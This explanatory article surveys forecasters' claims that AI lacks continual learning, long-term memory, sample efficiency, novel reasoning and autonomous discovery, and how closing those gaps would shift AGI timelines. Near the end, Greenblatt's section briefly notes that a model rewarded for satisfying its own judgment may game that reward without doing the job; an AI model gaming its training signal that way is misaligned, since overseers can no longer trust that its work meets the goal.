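# Missing capabilities as signposts for AI timelines: continual learning, memory, sample efficiency, novel problem solving and scientific discovery

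## What a missing-capability milestone is

A missing-capability milestone is an ability that a forecaster believes current artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack, and whose appearance would lead that forecaster to expect advanced AI sooner. The usual example is learning on the job. A newly hired video editor improves over the first six months by noticing what the employer likes, but a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, normally starts its thousandth assignment with the same abilities it had on its first. Some forecasters conclude from this that AI able to replace the editor is still years away.

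### Timelines and what they date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, but most people quote a single year. That year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which tracks two forecasters' predictions going back to 2018, treats a single year as a median.

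A median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people, doesn't show how the probability is spread across years. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote that he thinks the yearly chance of AGI is fairly high until about 2030 and then drops, because developers cannot keep increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold every year. Someone with that view can put the median in the 2030s and still consider AGI in 2028 a serious possibility.

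The wording of the question also changes the forecast date, sometimes by decades. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks some of them for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. It also describes the end point in two ways, as "high-level machine intelligence" and as "full automation of labor". The first means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

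Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024. Their 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042 (down from 2061 in the 2016 round), and their date for the automation of all occupations was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date for occupations should be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round. Neither year deserves much weight by itself, because only 10 percent of the people invited responded to the latest survey and it probably underrepresents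 the leading AI companies.

Definitions of AGI vary too. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has compared several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind uses five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and other definitions are based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits. Transformative AI is a related term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, although the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found that some people use the term for much smaller reorganisations of industry, including effects AI already has.

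Under some interpretations of the term, AGI already exists. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rebutted a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3 percent said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

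In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median timeline for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Her example is AI research, and she imagines removing all the human researchers. AI reaches "adequacy" when the work would no longer stop completely without them. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when the work would go faster without the people. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her answer to "when will AI automate AI research?" therefore shifts by about three years depending on the definition, even though her view of the technology stays the same.

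### How developers make a language model, and what happens when people use it

The claim that something is missing starts from how language models work. A language model is a network of simulated neurons, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each neuron influences others. The weights start as random values. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of the information a model has about chemistry or French grammar enters the weights at this stage.

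Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people's judgments of the answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, as in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Patel says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the leading developers are currently betting on RLVR on millions of tasks across thousands of practice environments.

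After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stop changing. Telling the model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. If every conversation altered the weights, hostile users could train the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its earlier training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To teach the model something substantial, developers usually retrain it on the old and new material together.

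One exception is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers. It updates from use, but it learns one shared objective from more than 400 million requests a day and nothing specific to each user. Another is a model with 27 billion weights that rewrote some of its own weights, described in a preprint that researchers at six US universities posted in November 2026. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication, and every session in the experiment started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

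The contents of a model's context window do change during use. The window is the text and other data the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, any documents supplied with it and the conversation so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Good examples or corrections in the window can improve the model's answers for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

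A model stores far more data per token in its context than in its weights. Patel's essay on Dwarkesh Podcast works through the figures for Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. Its training text was 15 trillion tokens long, so the weights have room for about 0.075 bits per training token. During use, each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much as the weights have for each training token. These figures measure storage rather than how much the model has understood, but they show why context can preserve the details of an afternoon's work while the weights keep only a heavily compressed form of the training text. They also show why the context window can't keep growing indefinitely.

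A model does not automatically store material from its context in its weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

Patel gives an everyday example in his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He sometimes writes with a model, passage by passage, from an outline. The first few paragraphs it drafts are bad, so he rewrites one from scratch, shows the model his version and tells it bluntly that its own was no good. It then starts making good suggestions, but by the end of the session it has lost that understanding of his preferences.

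Patel's rewritten paragraph entered the context window, where it gave the model a better example to work from, so the model wrote better drafts with the same weights. When he opens a new session, the paragraph is no longer in the context window and the weights are unchanged, so the correction is lost. A human assistant who had taken the same correction would still remember it the next morning.

Many products reduce the loss. Claude can consult stored information from earlier chats, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from there. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimization he had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it. The dispute over whether such notes could ever count as learning is about the scaffold, the software around a model.

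### The form of the claim

Someone who makes a missing-capability claim has a long timeline because AI lacks some capability, and would shorten it if that capability appeared. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He also expected the value of the models to jump once developers solved continual learning, which is the ability to make lasting improvements from experience without losing existing abilities.

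If a capability X is necessary for AGI, the chance of AGI by a given year cannot be higher than the chance of X by that year. Suppose a forecaster puts AGI by 2035 at 30 percent and X by 2035 at 50 percent. If the forecaster then learns that X will arrive by 2035, the chance of AGI by that year should rise to 60 percent (30 divided by 50). If the forecaster had already put X at 90 percent, the same news would raise the chance of AGI only to about 33 percent. A necessary capability can therefore be a poor signpost if forecasters already expect it to arrive.

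Forecasters want signposts because they cannot observe AGI in advance. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* compares a slow scenario with a fast one and looks for early observations that would distinguish them. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that a milestone should help people gauge progress towards real-world impact, since constant AI announcements do not always reflect genuine advances.

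Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend without identifying a missing capability. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how models did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and steady, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If this trend persists, models will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

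That is good evidence against waiting for a sudden leap on tasks of this sort, but it bears less on Patel's complaint. He grants that a model can rewrite his podcast transcripts, yet he hires a person anyway because the person learns his preferences and the model does not. A success rate on separate tasks would not measure that difference.

Benchmark scores can also obscure a missing capability, since a total can rise while one of its parts stays at zero. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and give each one 10 percent of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A system could in principle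 reach 90 percent while still scoring zero on that ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would be "functionally impaired". They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

Calling X a missing capability therefore means claiming a difference in kind, so that more of what the models already do well will not make up for X. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes this for learning on the job. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each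 example, but he regards both as shortfalls of degree and thinks both are shrinking. If he is right, learning on the job should be tracked as a trend rather than a milestone. On the broader question of what AGI requires, Playtech reports that 52.4 percent of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods are enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

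### Five abilities

Five abilities recur in claims of this form: learning on the job, long-term memory, sample efficiency, reasoning on unfamiliar problems and autonomous scientific discovery. They overlap, and writers do not always distinguish between them.

Continual learning, or learning on the job, means making lasting improvements at a task by doing it. Long-term memory means storing information about what happened and retrieving it later, whether or not performance improves. For example, an assistant might recall every correction a user had made and still write bad drafts. Hendrycks and colleagues group much of both under "long-term memory storage", which they describe as the capability to continually learn new information.

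Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes sample efficiency as how much data a learner needs in a domain before it can operate fluently and competently there. A system could permanently retain what it learns and still need a million examples where a person needs three. Learning on the job takes both retention and sample efficiency, because one job supplies few examples and a slow learner would get little from them.

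Reasoning on unfamiliar problems can take place entirely within one session, and the solver need not retain anything afterwards. The solver must, however, have no practised routine to fall back on. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for instance, a person must work out an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning in the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, but none for the part that uses this kind of test.

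Unlike the other four, which are abilities, autonomous scientific discovery is an achievement. A system must establish something that nobody knew, without people steering the work. It may use all four abilities to do this, or manage without some of them. Surveys already use a version of this milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

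## What forecasters say current systems lack

Dwarkesh Patel lengthened his AI timeline after trying to use language models for his podcast. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimates that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, the kind language models should do best. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve with practice.

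Patel thinks that teaching a model by rewriting its prompt is much like teaching the saxophone through written notes alone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In his analogy, each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and Patel allows that written summaries may work better in software engineering, where most of the material is already text.

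### Patel's dates

Patel thinks fewer than 25 percent of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on the podcast that even in that case companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel agrees that more data would let models do many subtasks passably, but he doubts that a model that never builds up context could do the whole job.

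Patel gives even odds that AI will be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, a later date than Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas proposed. They expected that by the end of 2026 a user could ask an AI to do the taxes and leave it to search through emails and orders, chase missing invoices and file the form. Patel expects this to take longer because a model practising such work must act for perhaps two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Developers also have no record of people using computers that compares with the text they used to train language models. He adds that even ideas that look simple in hindsight take time to develop, since two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. He based the 2028 date on an analogy with language models, because computer use in 2025 seemed to him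 about as advanced as language was at GPT-2, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years.

Patel's 2032 date for learning on the job has less support. He sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but he notes that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years before his essay. That is a reason to think a lot can change in seven years, but it is little evidence of how hard this particular problem is.

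Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress* (Patel, 2025) made a further argument based on what AI companies were buying. They pay a chain of suppliers to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is a waste if models will soon learn on the job, because they could then pick up Excel the way a new employee does, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

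Patel accepts that teaching a model to use a common tool such as a browser once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but he argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will face another small task of this sort the next day, so building a training pipeline for each one wouldn't be worthwhile.

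The anecdote is stronger evidence than the spending. A company with no idea when models will get better at learning would still buy practice environments, because models that can use Excel make money now.

In December Patel predicted that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. His earlier date of 2032 falls within that range, so his forecast had hardly changed. He expected AGI, which he defined roughly as the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, to take a decade or two. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant advances in continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars from their models, but that he will be saying AGI still needs something else.

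Patel defends moving the goalposts in this way. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, but it could not. He thinks the honest response is to admit that work involves more than he had realised. This is reasonable, but it makes continual learning a weaker signpost, because a forecaster who expects to find another missing capability after this one should shorten their timeline less when continual learning is solved.

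### Karpathy, Sutskever and Hassabis

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has a longer list of missing capabilities. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that an AI agent should be something like an intern one might hire, and that nobody would hire the current ones. He said they were not intelligent enough, handled images and sound too poorly, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He expected fixing all this to take about a decade. Asked why a decade, Karpathy cited some 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said that on average it "just feels like a decade" to him.

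On memory, Karpathy suggests that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into lasting changes. Language models have no such stage.

Karpathy also found that coding agents were poor at writing code that nobody had written before. He had just written nanochat, some 8,000 lines of code that cover every step in building a simple version of ChatGPT. He wrote his own code to keep eight processors synchronised during training, but the agents he tried kept pushing him to use the standard component. AI research consists largely of new code, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, and he gave this as one reason for his longer timeline. The example comes from one unusual project, and coding agents change a lot in a year. Karpathy himself found the best model of the day surprisingly good compared with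 what had existed a year earlier.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the trouble to one cause, poor generalisation. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models carry over far less of what they have learned to new situations than people do. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are an extreme case of the first.

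This would explain a pattern that puzzles Sutskever. A model passes very hard tests, but when asked to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first. He also suspects that researchers choose training tasks that resemble the published tests because they want good results on release day. If so, the models will do worse on other tasks than their scores suggest.

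Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than current AI systems, not just a head start from evolution. He accepts that evolution helps with sight and movement. When he cites the observation by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that a young person can learn to drive in about ten hours, he adds that the learner already has excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either.

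Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He thinks current methods will keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them to Patel, so outsiders cannot judge whether they support the near or far end of his range.

In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory as missing capabilities. He also complained that systems were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He put the most stress on invention, asking whether an AI that can play Go at the level of a world champion could have invented the game, or arrived at relativity from the information Einstein had.

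He nevertheless thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. His list is about as long as Karpathy's, but his date is several years earlier. The dates must differ mostly because he expects researchers to solve such problems faster than Karpathy does, and neither man gave much evidence about how long that will take.

### Sutton's objection to language models

Patel, Karpathy and Hassabis describe capabilities to add to current systems, but Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He argued this in a 2025 conversation with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

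Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a language model learns to produce what a person would say, but in ordinary conversation it gets no feedback on whether its response was right, so it has no standard for checking its knowledge. It can predict people's words, but he denies that it predicts what will happen in the world in any serious sense, because it does not change when events contradict its output.

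Patel objected that models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas learning about the physical world requires acting in it. Patel then asked why developers could not begin with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who began with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to methods that make better use of computing power. His claim is about the field's history and leaves open whether language models will be an exception.

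Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that no amount of training before release could be enough. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Any agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

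The interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must build the simulator, notice where it differs from real roads and correct it, and he wants the agent to do this itself. The interviewer also suggested that assistants already learn, because they store memories about users and pick things up from context. Sutton answered that the assistants' weights never change. On his view, then, no memory feature built around a fixed model could close the gap, however useful. He still puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

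### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus of New York University, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, proposed their definition of AGI in 2025. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. Each group suggests an underlying ability.

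| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

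A third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. A forecaster who extrapolates the gain in a straight line to predict when AGI will arrive is therefore assuming that these three abilities will start to improve.

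Hendrycks and colleagues list abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for physical spaces, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and continual learning among the remaining barriers. They considered a perfect score unlikely within a year and gave no date for when one might come.

The method has weaknesses, and the paper acknowledges some of them. Equal weighting is only one choice among many. People grade the systems by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. The theory describes how people differ from one another, so an ability that nearly every adult has to about the same degree would barely show up in such data, though a machine might lack it entirely. The framework leaves out physical skills, and a high score is not a forecast of how many jobs AI could do.

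As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It had none for models released in 2026, so the table describes the technology as it stood in 2025.

### The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems. He sees more unpublished research than Patel does, but he also has a product to sell and has predicted progress too early before. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would do 90 percent of coding by September.

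In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested one way continual learning could prove easy. In-context learning emerged from pretraining without developers designing it. If developers now rewarded models for using information from earlier sessions, the models might learn to take notes or adjust themselves without anyone working out how. Karpathy was not persuaded, because a model starts over with an empty context window every session. That is true of current models, but the proposal is meant to change it.

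Others expect AI itself to solve the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site and gave even odds that AI will learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, because he expects automated research to speed everything up. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's learning ability could work out an algorithm that researchers have failed to find for decades.

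Another reply is that the models are already good enough and businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Patel calls this an excuse. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI with human abilities would be easier to bring in because it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes and would come without the risk of a bad hire. This is a fair answer if the AI matches a person, but it doesn't show how much of today's shortfall comes from missing abilities and how much from ordinary caution about security or liability.

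### Comparing the lists

Only Patel says plainly he would expect far more from AI once a particular gap closed. For the others, the last column of this table is inferred from how each describes the problem.

| Person | What is missing | Date | What should change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning on the job | Even odds by 2032; AGI in one to two decades from December 2025 | A model that improves over months from ordinary feedback, as an employee does |
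| Karpathy | Intelligence, handling of images and sound, computer use, continual learning | About a decade from October 2025 | An agent that people would hire as an intern, or good original code |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalization | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 | A model that masters a new field after little practice |
| Hassabis | Reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency, invention | 3 to 5 years from January 2025 | A system that produces a theory as original as relativity |
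| Sutton | Goals, and learning from experience | None attached to the argument | A system that keeps learning from the results of its own actions |
| Marcus, with Hendrycks and colleagues | Five barriers, including memory storage and hallucination | Not within a year of October 2025 | High scores on all ten abilities |

The dates refer to different events, so their average would have no clear meaning. Patel's 2032 is for one ability, Karpathy's decade is for agents that work like employees, and Sutskever's range is for a learner that goes on to surpass people.

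Nearly all of these people mention continual learning or long-term memory, their most striking agreement. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton all discussed the topic with the same interviewer, Patel. Karpathy introduced it as something Patel had already brought up, and Sutskever remarked that Patel had advocated it more than others had. Sutton's view is the most clearly independent of Patel's, since he has worked on learning from experience for decades. Hassabis, and Hendrycks and colleagues, also identified memory as a gap independently of Patel.

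Forecasters disagree about how to fill the gap. Sutton considers reinforcement learning the foundation of intelligence and thinks that researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person. Karpathy told Patel that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, and that animals are a poor guide because evolution has built so much into them. They also disagree about the value of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues base a tenth of their score on it, whereas Karpathy suspects that models know too much and would reason better with some of it removed. Sutskever thinks a superintelligence might start out like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly. Such a system would do badly on a test of general knowledge.

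Hassabis's list, the oldest, is also the most clearly out of date. In January 2025 he named reasoning as a missing attribute. In the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast in which he lengthened his timeline, Patel wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did reason, because they broke problems down and corrected themselves when a line of thought wasn't working. GPT-5's reasoning score also suggests that models can now reason. In December Patel wrote that models had achieved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he and others had once thought would be enough for AGI, but he still put AGI a decade or two away.

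## Why closing a gap might shorten timelines

A forecaster who thinks advanced AI is far off because models can't learn on the job is making four claims: current systems lack this ability, advanced AI needs it, developers will take a long time to build it, and few other obstacles would remain once they did. Each claim affects how much the forecast should change when the ability appears. If models already have it, there is no future breakthrough to watch for. If advanced AI doesn't need it, or if everyone expects it next year, its arrival should change the forecast little. And if several other problems remain, solving this one brings advanced AI only slightly closer.

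### Is the ability absent?

Patel's critics accept that a released model's weights normally stay fixed, but they dispute whether this stops the model from getting better at a job. Patel's evidence is mostly that he couldn't get his podcast tools past five out of ten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks much of this is due to how Patel used the models. A few paragraphs of Patel's own writing improved a model's drafts, so he could save such examples and start each session with them. To keep Claude Code from undoing an optimization because it has lost the reason for it, a programmer could write the reason in a code comment. Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know whether that works yet.

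Zvi also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair. Many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and then a residency. Hardly any company has put that much effort into preparing a model for one job, and it rarely makes sense to try while models are improving this quickly.

In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt says he thinks simple fine-tuning (training a finished model further on examples of the task), combined with a little reinforcement learning, would probably fix Patel's podcast problem. No developer had turned this into an easy feature. If he is right, Patel's experience shows the limits of products in 2025, not that no method exists. But Patel's editors improved without anyone building a training run for each part of their work. The missing ability is therefore improving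 from ordinary feedback with little extra effort. People are still better at this, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also argues.

### Is it necessary?

Patel (2025) bases his case for necessity on what jobs involve. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that a worker does a hundred things a day that take judgment and knowledge of the situation, and that these differ between people and from day to day. Developers cannot list them in advance, so he concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job.

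Dario Amodei disagreed when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He thinks broad training plus learning within the context window may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and will at least get most of the way there. He said that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and that Claude Code users seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that a codebase is a written record of what programmers have learned, and that few other jobs have such a record. Amodei took this as support for his view, because the model had learned from its context what a new employee might need six months to learn.

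Both could be right if AI needs to learn on the job only where knowledge stays in people's heads instead of in good records. Video editing falls somewhere in between. Amodei would have the AI study past edits and interviews, read what viewers say online and question Patel's staff. To do this, the AI must use a computer reliably, which he considers one of the real obstacles to deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in 15 months.

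A longer context window might cover the remaining cases. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sets out the optimists' argument that if employees become productive after six months, a model could keep all six months in its window. Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes per token, so a window of 10 million tokens would take up 3.2 terabytes of working memory, though newer designs need less. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem. But *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* describes learning in context as a choice among hypotheses the model can already represent. On that view, a longer context won't help if the right hypothesis lies far outside that set. This limitation would matter more for original research than for learning an employer's taste in video clips.

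Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is more dismissive of continual learning than Amodei. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he calls it a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers, and predicts that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. He may be right, but the systems he describes don't exist yet.

The answer also depends on which event the forecast is about. Memory storage is one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, so their AGI requires it by definition, while transformative AI does not. Zvi expects that even models stuck near their mid-2025 level would transform the economy, because companies would reorganize work around what the models do well instead of fitting them into jobs designed for people. Patel measures the models against those jobs, which is partly why he expects much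 less from them.

### Will it take long?

Patel's comparison with o1, which OpenAI released two years after GPT-4, suggests that even simple ideas take a long time to develop. But Zvi attributes most of those two years to having the idea and committing to it. He thinks developers needed only about four months to go from knowing that it worked to a full implementation, though he gives no source for that figure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives considerable weight to long timelines but still thinks this limitation could last only until someone finds a "magic trick". If so, how long the limitation has already lasted is weak evidence of how much longer it will last.

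Researchers' predictions differ widely too. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer, and Amodei told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Nested Learning, a Google design that had excited many researchers, probably just makes a model forget a little less. He added that such systems still rely on people to give them neatly organized data. In June 2026 Patel still described learning on the job as the next big breakthrough.

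In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Kokotajlo accepted most of Patel's June 2025 essay and called online learning their only serious disagreement. His median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2028. He roughly equated Patel's tax-filing milestone with the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, which he expected in early 2028. He gave online learning even odds of arriving by the end of that year because he expected superhuman coders to speed up research on algorithms, leading to full automation of AI research and a further speedup. An innovation that looks due in 2032 would then arrive a few months after the coders. In *AI 2027*, the early version of online learning is crude. Developers train the model again every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work, until better methods replace this approach.

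Patel doubts that automated researchers could solve the problem. He also thinks AI companies' spending counts against Kokotajlo's sequence, because he sees them paying to train models in skills that an automated AI researcher doesn't need, such as a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. But a company can try to automate research and sell office software at the same time.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives a reason to take Kokotajlo's order seriously. It predicts that the first AI to match people at AI research will generalize worse and need more data than they do, but will compensate with more copies and faster thinking. Such a system can help invent a way of learning that it does not yet have. The paper accepts that a shortage of human data would slow progress, but argues that it would slow each stage by about the same proportion. For example, if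 successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 percent delay would make them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each would still take half as long as the one before. The conclusion would fail if the shortage got worse from one stage to the next.

### Greenblatt's comparison with a human lifetime

Greenblatt sees the gap as a difference of degree and objects to treating it as one of kind. He doesn't object to Patel's dates, since his own median for the point when "things go crazy" was about 2032. Models judge their own work unreliably, which is a particular problem in training because a model rewarded for satisfying its own judgment may find ways to do so without doing the job well.

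In the same reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts that developers will work around poor sample efficiency. They can build many practice environments, use a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and train a model once on far more data than any person sees, then deploy it many times. He therefore expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

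He supports this with a calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. When he wrote in 2025, developers were approaching training runs of 10²⁷ operations, equal to roughly 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each example as a very capable person, using about as much computation as a brain, a single training run would almost immediately produce something vastly superhuman. On this argument, human-level sample efficiency with human-level computation would be a late and dramatic event. A weaker form, or one that needs more computation, is more likely.

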